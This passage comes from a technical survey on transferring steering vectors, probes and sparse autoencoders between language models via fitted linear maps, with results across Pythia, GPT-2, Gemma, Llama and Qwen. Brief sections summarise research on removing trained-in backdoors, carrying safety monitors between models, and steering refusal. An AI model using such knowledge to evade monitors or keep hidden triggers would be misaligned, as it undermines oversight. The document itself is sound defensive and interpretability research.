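McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, views rotations much more favourably. McCann compared nine training runs of Pythia-70m that differ only in random seed. An autoencoder from one run usually failed on another run's activations, and from the third layer on it did worse than predicting the mean activation. With a single Procrustes rotation, fitted on one batch of text, it recovered 85 to 99 percent of the variance. The fitted rotations were also statistically indistinguishable from random rotations, which is consistent with the idea that the axes of one run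 are unrelated to those of another.

I don't think these two results conflict as much as they seem to, because they measure different things.

Sweeney's *R*² measures how closely the mapped activation matches the target model's own activation for the same token. McCann's measure is a much easier test, because it checks only how well the autoencoder reconstructs the rotated activation. On a toy model with 104,000 parameters, McCann gave the autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and it still recovered 94 to 98 percent of the variance. A rotation that lines up the main directions of variation could therefore restore reconstruction while pairing many individual features wrongly.

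McCann's other measurements suggest that this happens to some extent. For each latent in the Pythia autoencoder, McCann compared when it fired on one run's activations with when it fired on the other run's rotated activations for the same text. The average correlation was 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer, which is far from a full match but well above the 0.01 to 0.08 without a rotation.

**Directions tied to output words.** Murphy and Brostow fit their maps on directions instead of activations. They get these directions from the Jacobian lens, which finds, for each word, the direction at a chosen layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, at the current position or later. To compute it, they measure how small changes at that layer affect the final layer, average these effects over many texts, and map the word's output weights back through the average. Each word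 that appears in both vocabularies then provides one pair of vectors for the fit.

They tested this on 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families. They fitted each map on 6,000 words and then used it to carry the directions of 300 other words, none of which shared a stem with the words in the fit. A good carried vector should have the right side effects as well as promoting its own word. For example, steering towards "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". So they recorded how steering changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words, and correlated these changes with the ones that the target model's native vector produced:

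| Map | Correlation at mid-depth | Correlation in late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation with each model's axes rescaled | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Murphy and Brostow summarise this as a rotation recovering 92 percent of the best linear map. That figure is a ratio between two correlations, not a share of steering strength. The rotation was at least as good at promoting the intended word itself. At mid-depth, it made that word the top prediction in 95.5 percent of cases, compared with 91.7 percent for ridge regression.

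The middle row of the table helps explain what ridge regression adds. Here the researchers use each model's own covariance to even out the variation along its axes, rotate, and then restore the target model's pattern of variation. This closes most of the gap between a plain rotation and ridge regression, so a plain rotation seems to fall short mainly because it doesn't rescale along each model's axes, not because it misses a more complicated skew between the models.

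Normalisation may partly explain why rotations do so well. If one stretched the residual stream along some axis, RMSNorm would rescale different activations by different factors, and no later linear step could undo that. The angles between directions in such a model are therefore meaningful, whereas without normalisation they would be arbitrary. But this argument applies to each model separately, so it doesn't explain why two models would have the same angles. Also, when Murphy and Brostow replaced the normalisation in a small image model with a different function, the rotation did no worse relative to ridge regression than before. They conjecture that models learn similar relations between concepts because they learn from the same world.

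When two models are very different, the choice of map matters less than how different they are. Murphy and Brostow mapped directions from language models into image classifiers whose training included no text. The rotation raised the score of the intended class by 3.1 nats relative to the others, and ridge regression raised it by 3.7. The classifier's native vector raised it by 13.5, so both maps produced less than a third of its effect.

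**Maps from the output vocabulary alone.** *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber et al., 2025) fits a map without running any text through the models. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing the final residual stream with that token's unembedding vector. The paper's method, Emb2Emb, takes two models with the same tokenizer and uses least squares to map one model's unembedding vectors to the other's for 100,000 tokens. It then applies this map to steering vectors from the middle layers.

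This can work because the residual stream is a running sum, so a vector added at a middle layer can still reach the final layer and raise the scores of tokens with similar unembedding vectors. Lee and colleagues transferred steering vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter model. They also transferred toxicity-reducing vectors between GPT-2 models of different sizes. In most cases, the transferred vector's effect followed a similar pattern to that of the target model's own vector. They didn't report steering results for Gemma 2, where the token vectors of different model sizes were arranged less similarly.

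A map fitted on unembedding vectors alone should become less reliable further from the output, because more layers can then transform the added vector. Murphy and Brostow's results across model families support this. With these maps, the correlation between side effects was 0.68 at mid-depth and in late layers, but only 0.44 to 0.48 about a quarter of the way through the model. Maps fitted on Jacobian directions still reached about 0.85 at that depth.

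### Low-rank and nonlinear maps

A low-rank map keeps only the most strongly paired directions. This leaves fewer parameters to estimate, but it can also remove features that vary little. When Murphy and Brostow steered the Qwen vision-language model, a full rotation made it name the new object in 87 percent of tests, compared with 74 percent for a rotation limited to 300 dimensions.

Nonlinear maps are more flexible than ridge regression and can capture relationships that no matrix can. Sudakov and colleagues' MATCHA includes a small neural network, for example, and Sadeghi and Becker mention earlier work that transferred steering vectors with autoencoders. But a nonlinear map *f* doesn't send a direction *v* to a single direction in the target model. The change it produces, *f*(*x* + *v*) − *f*(*x*), depends on the activation *x*, so one steering vector in the source model can become a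 different vector at every token.

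## Rules for carrying steering vectors, probes and autoencoders through the map

How to carry a vector through a fitted map depends on what the vector is for. A steering vector changes the activation and a probe measures it, so even if the two are identical in the source model, they may need to become different vectors in the target model.

### Steering vectors and probes

Let *x* be a source activation and *y* the target activation for the same token, with the forward map *y* ≈ *Mx* + *p*. Adding a steering vector *v* to *x* changes the mapped activation from *Mx* + *p* to *M*(*x* + *v*) + *p*. The offset *p* cancels in the difference, so the steering vector for the target model is *Mv*.

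A probe *w* gives the score *w*·*x*. The target model only has *y*, so the probe needs an estimate of *x*, which comes from the reverse map *x* ≈ *Ny* + *q*. Substituting this gives

*w*·*x* ≈ *w*·(*Ny* + *q*) = (*N*ᵀ*w*)·*y* + *w*·*q*.

The rule for probes is therefore to multiply by the transpose of the reverse map. The constant *w*·*q* shifts all scores equally, so it doesn't change how texts rank, but it matters for a probe with a fixed threshold, such as a monitor that flags every text scoring above 2.

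Suppose, in a two-dimensional example with no offset, that the source activation is (*a*, *b*) and the matrix *M* has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the target activation is (*a* + *b*, *b*). The property of interest is *a*. In the source model, the vector (1, 0) works as both a steering vector and a probe, since adding it to the activation raises *a* by 1 and its dot product with the activation is *a*.

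- **Steering:** *M* sends (1, 0) to (1, 0). Adding this to the target activation gives (*a* + 1 + *b*, *b*), exactly as if *a* had been larger by 1.
- **Probing:** The reverse map has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and its transpose sends (1, 0) to (1, −1). This probe's score is (*a* + *b*) − *b* = *a*, as it should be.

With *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the target activation is (5, 2). The correct probe gives 3, while (1, 0) gives 5 because it computes *a* + *b*. If *b* represented text length, the wrong probe would give long texts high scores whether or not they had the property. The opposite mistake, steering with the correct probe's direction (1, −1), has the same effect as raising *a* by 2 and lowering *b* by 1.

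The two rules give the same vector when *N* = *M*ᵀ, because then *Nᵀ* = *M*. This holds for a rotation, whose inverse is its transpose, and for a Procrustes map between models of different widths, which uses *Q* in one direction and *Q*ᵀ in the other. It doesn't hold for the maps that Chen and colleagues train to undo each other, since two maps can be inverses without being transposes.

Lee and Kondor (2026) reach the same distinction in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* by studying the output layer. Suppose two models of equal width give every token the same score on every input. Each model computes the scores by multiplying its final activation by a matrix with one row per token, so each row acts as a probe for that token. Lee and Kondor prove that, under mild conditions, an invertible matrix *A* relates the two models. The rows of one model are *A* times the rows of the other, while the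 activations differ by the inverse transpose of *A*, so the two changes cancel in the score. Separately trained models never agree this exactly, but the paper also gives an approximate version of the theorem. Because that version also concerns the final layer, it is stronger evidence for the form of the rule than for its success in middle layers.

A map can also be less accurate for probes than for steering vectors. Lee and Kondor point out that a map for a set of probes only has to be accurate in the directions that affect at least one probe's score. They use this to carry safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labelled examples from Mistral. The same does not hold for a steering vector, because any error in *Mv* is added to the residual stream, where later layers can respond to it.

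The rules also agree with two common ways of deriving vectors from labelled texts. Let *d* be the difference between the average source activations of the two classes. If the target activations were exactly *Mx* + *p*, the same difference in the target model would be *Md*, as the steering rule requires. Sadeghi and Becker build their probes from *S*⁻¹*d*, where *S* is the covariance of activations within each class. Multiplying by *S*⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. In the target model the covariance would be *MSM*ᵀ, and the probe would be

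(*MSM*ᵀ)⁻¹*Md* = (*M*⁻¹)ᵀ*S*⁻¹*d*,

which is what the probe rule gives. (Their actual probes add a regularisation term to *S*, so the match is only approximate.)

### What the wrong rule costs

Sadeghi and Becker tested how much the choice of rule matters by swapping the two rules. They carried truthfulness and sentiment vectors between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, probing with the kind of probe just described and steering with mean differences. The table gives each carried vector's performance as a share of the native vector's, with probing measured above chance. Each range covers four combinations of models and concepts.

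| | Between Llama and Qwen | Into Gemma | From Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, probe rule | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.86 to 0.91 | 0.89 to 0.91 |
| Probing, steering rule | 0.62 to 0.86 | −0.10 to 0.17 | 0.83 to 0.87 |
| Steering, steering rule | 0.54 to 0.93 | 0.44 to 0.72 | 0.62 to 0.81 |
| Steering, probe rule | 0.39 to 0.85 | 0.21 to 0.32 | −0.13 to 0.07 |

The right rule outperformed the wrong one in all twelve combinations for both tasks. With Gemma, the wrong rule can produce vectors that have no effect, but between Llama and Qwen its vectors still work to some extent, so anyone who tested only that pair might not notice the mistake.

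Gemma's own mean differences help explain this. They steer Gemma well but are poor probes. The one for truthfulness gives a random true answer a higher score than a random false one only 60 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Most of its length seems to lie along directions in which Gemma's activations vary for reasons unrelated to truth. A probe carried into Gemma by the steering rule probably ends up along the same directions, so its score mostly reflects that unrelated variation. When the probe rule carries Gemma's mean difference to Llama or Qwen, it preserves what the mean difference measures, which is mostly the unrelated variation, and the resulting vector barely steers either model.

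The researchers also tried a Procrustes rotation fitted on the same neutral text. A rotation carries probes and steering vectors by the same rule, so the wrong one can't be applied. Probes carried this way kept 80 to 95 percent of their native performance in ten of the twelve combinations, but only 57 and 76 percent in the other two, both for sentiment going into Gemma. The near-total failures in the table therefore come from using the forward matrix on a probe, not from the text used for fitting.

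All the large failures involve one model, so it's hard to say how much the wrong rule would typically hurt results with other models. But there is no reason to risk it, since using the right rule only takes a second regression.

### Whether to add the offset

Chen and colleagues drop the offset when they carry a steering vector, and so does *VERS*. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, which carries vectors between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, keeps the offset *p*, so the mapped vector is *Mv* + *p*. This treats the steering vector as an activation, although it is a difference between two average activations.

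Suppose the matrix in the earlier example came with an offset of (0, 3). The steering vector (1, 0) should stay (1, 0), but adding the offset makes it (1, 3), which has a cosine of only 0.32 with the right direction. Several things then go wrong:

- The length of the source vector starts to matter. If it is ten times as long, the result is (10, 3), with a cosine of 0.96. Researchers usually normalise steering vectors on the assumption that only their direction matters.
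- Opposite vectors no longer have opposite results. The vector (−1, 0) becomes (−1, 3).
- Vectors for unrelated behaviours become more alike, because they all contain the same offset. Even a vector of zeros turns into a push along (0, 3).

The size of the problem depends on how long *p* is compared with *Mv*. The offset is roughly the average target activation minus the mapped average source activation, so it could be long in a model whose activations share a large common component. The paper doesn't discuss what the offset contributes, but its carried vectors worked, which suggests the offset was fairly short or pointed in a harmless direction. A simple check would be to steer with *p* alone, which would also show whether part of the measured effect is unrelated to the behaviour being steered.

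### Setting the strength again

Even when the direction of *Mv* is right, its length is a poor guide to steering strength. Ridge regression shortens some directions more than others, and activation scale differs greatly between models. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, a typical activation has a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. They therefore rescale the carried vector to length 1 and add it with a strength proportional to the length of the current activation.

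This makes strengths more comparable but doesn't solve the problem. A push of 10 percent of the activation's length was reasonable in Llama and Qwen. In Gemma it disturbed predictions on unrelated text about 100 times as much as the researchers wanted, so they used 1 percent there. A vector could also look better just because it pushes the model harder, so they compare carried and native vectors at strengths that shift the next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same amount.

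*VERS* also normalises the vector after mapping it, scales it by the length of the activation, and then chooses the strength for each target model using development questions. In the 1.7-billion-parameter source model, the steering vector at the chosen strength is as long as the activation, but it is applied only at paragraph breaks.

Chen and colleagues don't use a fixed push. For a normalised steering vector *v*, they replace each activation *h* with

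*h* + (*z* − *h*·*v*)*v*,

where *z* is the average value of *h*·*v* on text in the desired language. This sets the activation's component along *v* to the level that is normal for, say, German text. After carrying *v* to another model, they recompute *z* there. The direction comes from the source model, but the strength still requires running German text through the target model.

Normalising can turn noise into a full-strength steering vector. If the map has shrunk a rare feature's direction almost to nothing, what remains could be mostly noise. It therefore makes sense to check how much the map has shrunk a vector, compared with other vectors, before rescaling it.

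### Carrying a whole autoencoder

Each latent in a sparse autoencoder has an encoder that measures the activation *x*, like a probe, and a decoder vector that adds to the reconstruction, like a steering vector. The source model's autoencoder computes its latents as *f* = *σ*(*Ex* + *b*₁) and its reconstruction as *Df* + *b*₂, where *E* and *D* are the encoder and decoder matrices, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are constant vectors, and *σ* determines which latents fire.

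To use it on a target activation *y*, Chen and colleagues map *y* to the source model, apply the autoencoder, and map the reconstruction back. The first two steps give

*f* = *σ*(*E*(*Ny* + *q*) + *b*₁) = *σ*((*EN*)*y* + (*Eq* + *b*₁)),

and the last step gives

*M*(*Df* + *b*₂) + *p* = (*MD*)*f* + (*Mb*₂ + *p*).

This has the form of an ordinary autoencoder for the target model. Its encoder matrix is *EN* and its decoder matrix is *MD*, so the probe rule transforms every encoder direction and the steering rule transforms every decoder vector. The offsets affect only the constants. Once these products are computed, the source model is no longer needed.

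The derivation requires everything outside *σ* to be affine. Published autoencoders for GPT-2 apply LayerNorm to their input, which breaks this condition, so the researchers trained their own for that pair.

The next table shows how well the autoencoders work in the larger model without further training. Added loss is the increase in next-token loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. The round-trip row, calculated from the stitching results above, uses the two maps with no autoencoder in between.

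| | Pythia 70m to 160m | GPT-2 small to medium | Gemma 2 2B to 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance, original in smaller model | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Unexplained variance, carried to larger model | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Added loss, original in smaller model | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Added loss, round trip only | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Added loss, carried to larger model | 2.16 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

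For Gemma, the unexplained variance doubles from 0.21 in the 2B model to 0.42 in the 9B model. The carried autoencoders are clearly better than random ones, but not good enough to use as they are.

The rank limit probably explains part of this, but it seems to matter more for some pairs than others. For Gemma, the round trip and the original autoencoder together add 0.80 to the loss, close to the 0.85 that the carried autoencoder adds. For GPT-2 they add only 0.12, compared with 0.96. The losses needn't be additive, but a gap this large means that the rank limit can't be the main problem for GPT-2. Presumably the autoencoder reconstructs mapped activations poorly because they differ from the real GPT-2 small activations it was trained on, or its errors fall in directions that GPT-2 medium is especially sensitive to.

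A carried autoencoder is more useful as a starting point for training. Chen and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia-160m, starting either from random weights or from weights carried over from Pythia-70m. The autoencoders that started from carried weights needed 30 to 50 percent less compute to explain around 90 percent of the variance, including the compute used to fit the maps. Their decoder vectors also turned less during training than those that started from random weights, which suggests that many were already near their final directions.

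This comparison leaves out the compute needed to train the small model's autoencoder. The researchers estimate that a full training run takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations for Pythia-70m and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for Pythia-160m. Half of the larger figure is 6 × 10¹⁶, so fully training the smaller autoencoder just to speed up the larger one would use more compute than it saved. The method makes sense if the smaller autoencoder already exists or is useful in its own right.

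With small dictionaries, fitting the maps can take more compute than starting from a transferred autoencoder saves. Latents that never fire in the original autoencoder tend to stay dead in the new one. In both the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs, the fitted curves of error against compute are also flatter when training starts from the transferred autoencoder than when training from scratch, so the advantage of transfer should shrink as the training budget grows.

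**Skipping the activation map.** *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* fits a linear map from the latents of an existing Gemma 2 2B autoencoder directly to the activations of the 9B model, which gives each latent its own vector in the larger model. For latents related to capital letters, dogs and French, these vectors steered the 9B model more effectively than vectors that went through a map between activations. They also aren't confined to 2,304 dimensions, because the dictionary has many more latents than that. However, this map provides no encoders for the 9B model, so finding out when a latent fires still requires running the 2B model.

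### Which latents carry over

An average over the whole dictionary hides large differences between latents. Chen and colleagues therefore score each latent at every token by multiplying its activation by how much its decoder vector directly favours the actual next token. They correlate the original latent's scores in the smaller model with the carried latent's scores in the larger one. A high correlation means the two latents fire in similar places and promote similar predictions, though it doesn't show that the larger model uses the direction in the same way.

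They used this measure to compare structural and semantic latents. To tell the two apart, they had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the grammar and punctuation but replacing the content words. A sentence about buying three kinds of fruit might become one about fostering three kinds of animal. A latent counts as structural if it fires on every version, as one for the last comma of a list does, and as semantic if it fires only on some, as one for food does. The method is easy to run but makes mistakes, such as counting a latent for the word "But" as structural because the rewrites keep that word.

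In the GPT-2 pair, structural latents carried over more consistently than semantic latents, which had many of the best and many of the worst correlations. The Pythia and Gemma pairs looked broadly similar.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the polarisation may arise because larger models use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific concepts, while basic grammar stays much the same. Another possible explanation they give is that structural latents tend to fire more often, so they account for more of the variance, and a map that minimises squared error will preserve them first. A rare concept could then fail to carry over even if both models represent it equally well. Comparing structural and semantic latents that fire equally often would help to separate the two explanations. Without that comparison, the polarisation isn't good evidence that the larger model has different concepts.

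Chen and colleagues also transferred a few latents with known functions from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Two were entropy features, which affect the confidence of a prediction more than the choice of word. Such features have a large norm and lie mostly in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. Both features kept these two properties after the transfer, which is encouraging, but the test didn't measure whether they still changed the larger model's confidence.

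The researchers tested an attention-deactivation feature more thoroughly. An attention head often attends to the start-of-text marker when it has nothing useful to contribute, and this feature pushes a head towards doing so. They removed the feature's contribution to a head's input and measured how much the head's attention to the marker fell. They found a head in GPT-2 small whose attention to the marker fell and, after carrying the feature over, another in GPT-2 medium.

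GPT-2 medium has more than 200 attention heads after the layer in question, so finding one that responds as expected isn't very surprising by itself. The carried feature also had the opposite effect on a different head, activating it, which the researchers call somewhat mysterious. The feature seems able to play its old role in the larger model, but it may also do other things there.

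## How well carried vectors steer and probe the target model

Researchers usually compare a carried vector with the native vector, which they derive in the target model itself by the same method. If the native vector makes a model answer in German 80 percent of the time and the carried vector does so 60 percent of the time, the carried vector keeps 75 percent of the effect. This ratio can mislead when the native vector hardly works, because almost any carried vector will then score well by comparison.

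### Within a model family

The most detailed results come from Chen and colleagues, who carried their response-language vectors between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B in both directions, for 20 European languages. They ran 163 prompts that didn't ask for any particular language and used a language detector to count the responses in the intended one. Without steering, the share was never above 1 percent. The table gives some of the results with steering, in percent:

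| Language | 2B, native | 2B, carried from 9B | 9B, native | 9B, carried from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Average of all 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

Transfer is nearly perfect for German and fails completely for Czech, and most languages are close to one of these extremes. Chen and colleagues found that transfer tends to work better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText, the collection of web pages they used to fit the maps.

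The Greek results suggest that this comes from the map rather than from a difference in how the models represent rare languages. Both models have a native vector that produces Greek at least 85 percent of the time, so a suitable direction exists in each, but the vector carried from the 2B model to the 9B model produces Greek only 4 percent of the time. The map minimises average error on OpenWebText, which is almost entirely English, so getting the Greek direction wrong adds little to that error.

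The 9B model's averages include nine languages for which its native vectors worked less than 10 percent of the time. A fault in that part of the run seems more likely than a real weakness of the model, because the nine languages are consecutive in the alphabetical order of their codes, from "fr" to "ro", and the 2B model's native vectors work well for most of them. The carried vectors reached 53 to 69 percent in four of the nine (French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese), but this probably doesn't show that carrying a vector can improve it. Without these nine languages, the native vectors average 54 percent and the carried ones 18 percent.

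Vectors for instructions about format, such as the use of capital letters, did worse. Chen and colleagues carried them between the chat versions of the same two models. The carried vectors matched the native ones for some instructions but never beat them, and those from the smaller model were generally weak. The researchers suspect that the special tokens marking turns in a chat caused the problem, because they derived the vectors at the last token of a chat prompt, right after such markers, which don't occur in the web text used for the map. Some instructions also had only about ten pairs of prompts, so their vectors were probably noisy before the transfer.

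Probes gave better results. Chen and colleagues carried probes for eight classification datasets from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m. Probes that use the complete activation were about as accurate, on average, as probes trained directly on Pythia-160m. Sparse probes, which use only 1 to 50 latents of an autoencoder, beat probes on randomly chosen latents for most datasets but did poorly on the ones about code and language. Retraining the sparse probes on the same carried latents almost closed the gap to a probe trained directly on Pythia-160m, so the information had survived the transfer and only the weights on the latents were wrong.

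These experiments can't show that probes transfer better than steering vectors, because the probe and steering tests involved different pairs of models and different properties.

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* tests a wider range of behaviours with multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model would say that it can reach its goals better by being secretive. The score is the difference between the logits of the two answers. The 9B model's scores when steered with vectors from the 2B model correlated strongly with its scores under native steering on most tasks, and the squared differences were small.

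This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it is computed across questions at a fixed steering strength, and the 9B model already prefers some answers to others before any steering. At a strength of zero, the two sets of scores are identical and the correlation is exactly 1, so two useless vectors would also get a high correlation. Correlating the changes in score caused by steering would have been more informative.

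**Carrying a reasoning style to a much larger model.** *VERS* makes the largest jump in size, carrying a vector from Qwen3-1.7B to models with up to 235 billion parameters. The vector discourages the model from checking its own work. To build it, one network describes an activation in words, at a point where the model is about to write something like "Wait" or "But". An edit then replaces the predicted doubt with a prediction that the solution simply continues. A second network turns the original and edited descriptions back into activations. The steering vector is the average difference between these two activations over 35 such pairs, all from one solution to one competition problem.

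The next table shows results on 400 questions from MATH, a collection of competition-style problems, and 128 harder problems from recent competitions. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Qwen3 model | Tokens saved, MATH | Accuracy change, MATH | Accuracy change, harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 30% | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| 8B | 32% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B | 30% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
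| 235B | 35% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The direction clearly matters, because random directions sent through the same maps made the answers 4 to 7 percent longer. The savings are similar across sizes partly because, for each larger model, the researcher chose the steering strength that came closest to the small model's saving on development questions, among strengths that reduced accuracy only slightly there. The small losses on MATH are also weak evidence about reasoning quality, since the three larger models solve about 98 to 99 percent of these questions without steering. On the harder problems, the carried vector has the same drawback as the original, perhaps because it also suppresses checks that would have caught a mistake.

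*VERS* compares a carried vector with a native one using a simpler direction, the difference between average activations before ordinary paragraphs and before paragraphs that start with "Wait". The version derived in the 8B model saved 26.7 percent of tokens, and the version carried from the 1.7B model saved 22.0 percent, or 82 percent as much. The edited-description vector saved 31.9 percent, but it has no native counterpart in the 8B model, so it is unknown how much of its effect the transfer lost.

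Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a carried vector can help a model solve problems. They gave the source model the same questions with two prompts, one asking only for the final answer and one encouraging step-by-step reasoning, and took the average difference in activations as the vector. They then used a low-rank map to carry the vector to a target model of the same family, and added it at every layer while the target model received the answer-only prompt.

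Here is the accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in percent:

| Target model | Source model | Answer-only prompt | Same prompt with carried vector | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 14B | 9.2 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 7B | 16.0 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2B | 3.0 | 60.1 | 66.6 |

The carried vector helps almost as much as the step-by-step prompt, and it helps little where the prompt helps little. Gemma 2 2B is bad at these problems even with the step-by-step prompt, but its vector raises the 9B model from 3 to 60 percent, so the vector can't contain the ability to solve them. It seems to make the target model write out its reasoning, and the target model then solves the problems with its own ability. The steered models' longer answers fit this explanation, and Balasubramanian and colleagues interpret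 the results the same way.

They then tried to transfer the effect of post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Here the vector is the difference between a post-trained model and its base model. A vector from the 4B version of Qwen3 raised the 14B base model's score on AGIEval Math from 61.1 to 71.3 percent, above the post-trained 14B model's 67.8 percent. The post-trained 14B model is an odd baseline, though, because it scored below the post-trained 4B model on all four benchmarks and below its own base model on one of them. Transfer from the 14B model to the 4B model gave mixed results. In one setting, it lowered the 4B model's AGIEval Math score from 52.3 to 49.5 percent.

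These comparisons show that carried vectors can be useful, but not how much effectiveness they lose in the transfer, because the baselines are prompts and post-trained models rather than native vectors.

### Across model families

Models from different families usually differ in their training data and tokenizer as well as their size. Evidence here is newer and less uniform.

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which are behaviours deliberately trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. Using Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, they carried steering vectors that remove a backdoor from one model to another, and report that smaller models can help correct larger ones this way. They also propose a harder task, in which the backdoor is tied to useful knowledge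 that the intervention should preserve. Both this paper and *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* report that vectors affecting refusal can also carry over.

According to *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Oozeer and colleagues mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder as the map and had mixed or negative results with affine maps. One possible reason is that a backdoor comes from a small amount of special training, so two models are less likely to represent it in corresponding ways than a concept like sentiment. But Oozeer and colleagues also fitted the maps on the data they used to derive the steering vectors, so success is less surprising than it would be with maps fitted on unrelated text.

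Agarwal (2026) carried concept directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises the result as a win rate, which records whether steering has an effect at the best strength for each pair. Carried vectors had a win rate of 71.0 percent and native vectors 68.0 percent, a difference that isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.14). The win rate can't show much about carried vectors, including whether they transfer without loss, because the baseline's win rate was 65.7 percent, only 2.3 points below that of native vectors.

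More informative results come from models that take both text and images. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived vectors for six emotions from photographs of faces. They carried the vectors from Ministral-3-8B to Qwen3-VL-8B with a rotation fitted on 3,000 images, either neutral faces or ordinary pictures from ImageNet. They then added the vectors wherever the target model processes part of an image and measured how much the log-probability of the matching emotion rose. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025) as earlier work that carried vectors between independently trained text models.

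| Vector added to Qwen3-VL | Average cosine with native vector | Rise in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 1 | 4.96 |
| Carried, map fitted on neutral faces | 0.70 | 4.11 |
| Carried, map fitted on ImageNet | 0.47 | 3.33 |
| Copied without a map | about 0 | about 0 |

The carried vectors keep 83 and 67 percent of the native effect, more than one would expect from their cosines. Like the native vectors, they also lower the probability of the other five emotions, so they don't simply make the model more emotional.

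Another experiment by Xing and colleagues helps explain why vectors that point in quite different directions can have similar effects. They aligned three models and averaged their emotion vectors to find a small subspace that distinguishes the six emotions in all three. They then split each of Qwen3-VL's native vectors into the part inside this subspace and the remainder. The part inside steered slightly more strongly than the whole vector, while the remainder did very little. A native vector therefore seems to contain a large component that hardly affects the model's judgement of emotions. A carried vector that lacks this component can have a low cosine similarity with the native vector and still keep most of its effect.

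The averaged vectors also steered Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B, which had played no part in the averaging.

### Probes and steering vectors compared

Comparing how well probes and steering vectors transfer requires carrying both between the same models for the same concepts. Sadeghi and Becker did this for truthfulness and sentiment across the six ordered pairs of their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, giving twelve cases. They used one layer per model, about 44 percent of the way up, and a separate transfer rule for each kind of vector.

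They judged a probe by how often it gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing scores 50 percent, so they subtracted 50 percentage points from both the carried and native results before dividing one by the other.

For steering, they measured how far the vector shifts the model's preferences. For truthfulness, this is the change in the log-likelihood gap between the true answer and the best false answer. For sentiment, they gave the model the beginning of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words. They compared the carried and native vectors at strengths that had equal side effects on neutral text.

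The results, as a percentage of the native vector's performance, are as follows:

| Source and target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama to Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 |
| Qwen to Llama | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma to Llama | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 |
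| Gemma to Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 |

Carried probes kept 81 to 91 percent of native performance, and carried steering vectors kept 44 to 93 percent. The probe did better than the steering vector in 11 of the 12 cases, all but sentiment from Llama to Qwen. Steering losses averaged 42 percent for truthfulness and 25 percent for sentiment.

The gap between probing and steering is probably smaller than it looks, because the probe measure has a ceiling. The best native probes rank 96 to 98 percent of pairs correctly. If a native probe gets 97 percent right and the carried probe keeps 85 percent of its performance above chance, the carried probe gets 90 percent right and makes more than three times as many mistakes. Sadeghi and Becker therefore also measured how far apart each probe's average scores for the two classes are, in standard deviations. Carried probes keep only 65 to 79 percent of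 the native probes' separation. That is still a larger share than steering keeps in nine of the twelve cases, including all six for truthfulness.

A third concept, whether a model knows the answer to a question, gives clearer evidence because its native probes are further from the ceiling. The researchers asked the models factual questions, allowed them to answer "I don't know", and labelled a question as unknown to a model if none of its six answers was correct. Carried probes kept 89 to 96 percent of the native probes' performance above chance, or 82 to 92 percent when measured by the distance between the classes. Carried steering vectors produced only 30 to 79 percent of the increase in "I don't know" answers that native vectors produced, counted on questions where the model's wrong answers had been inconsistent. The probes transferred better than the steering vectors in all six model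 pairs by either probe measure.

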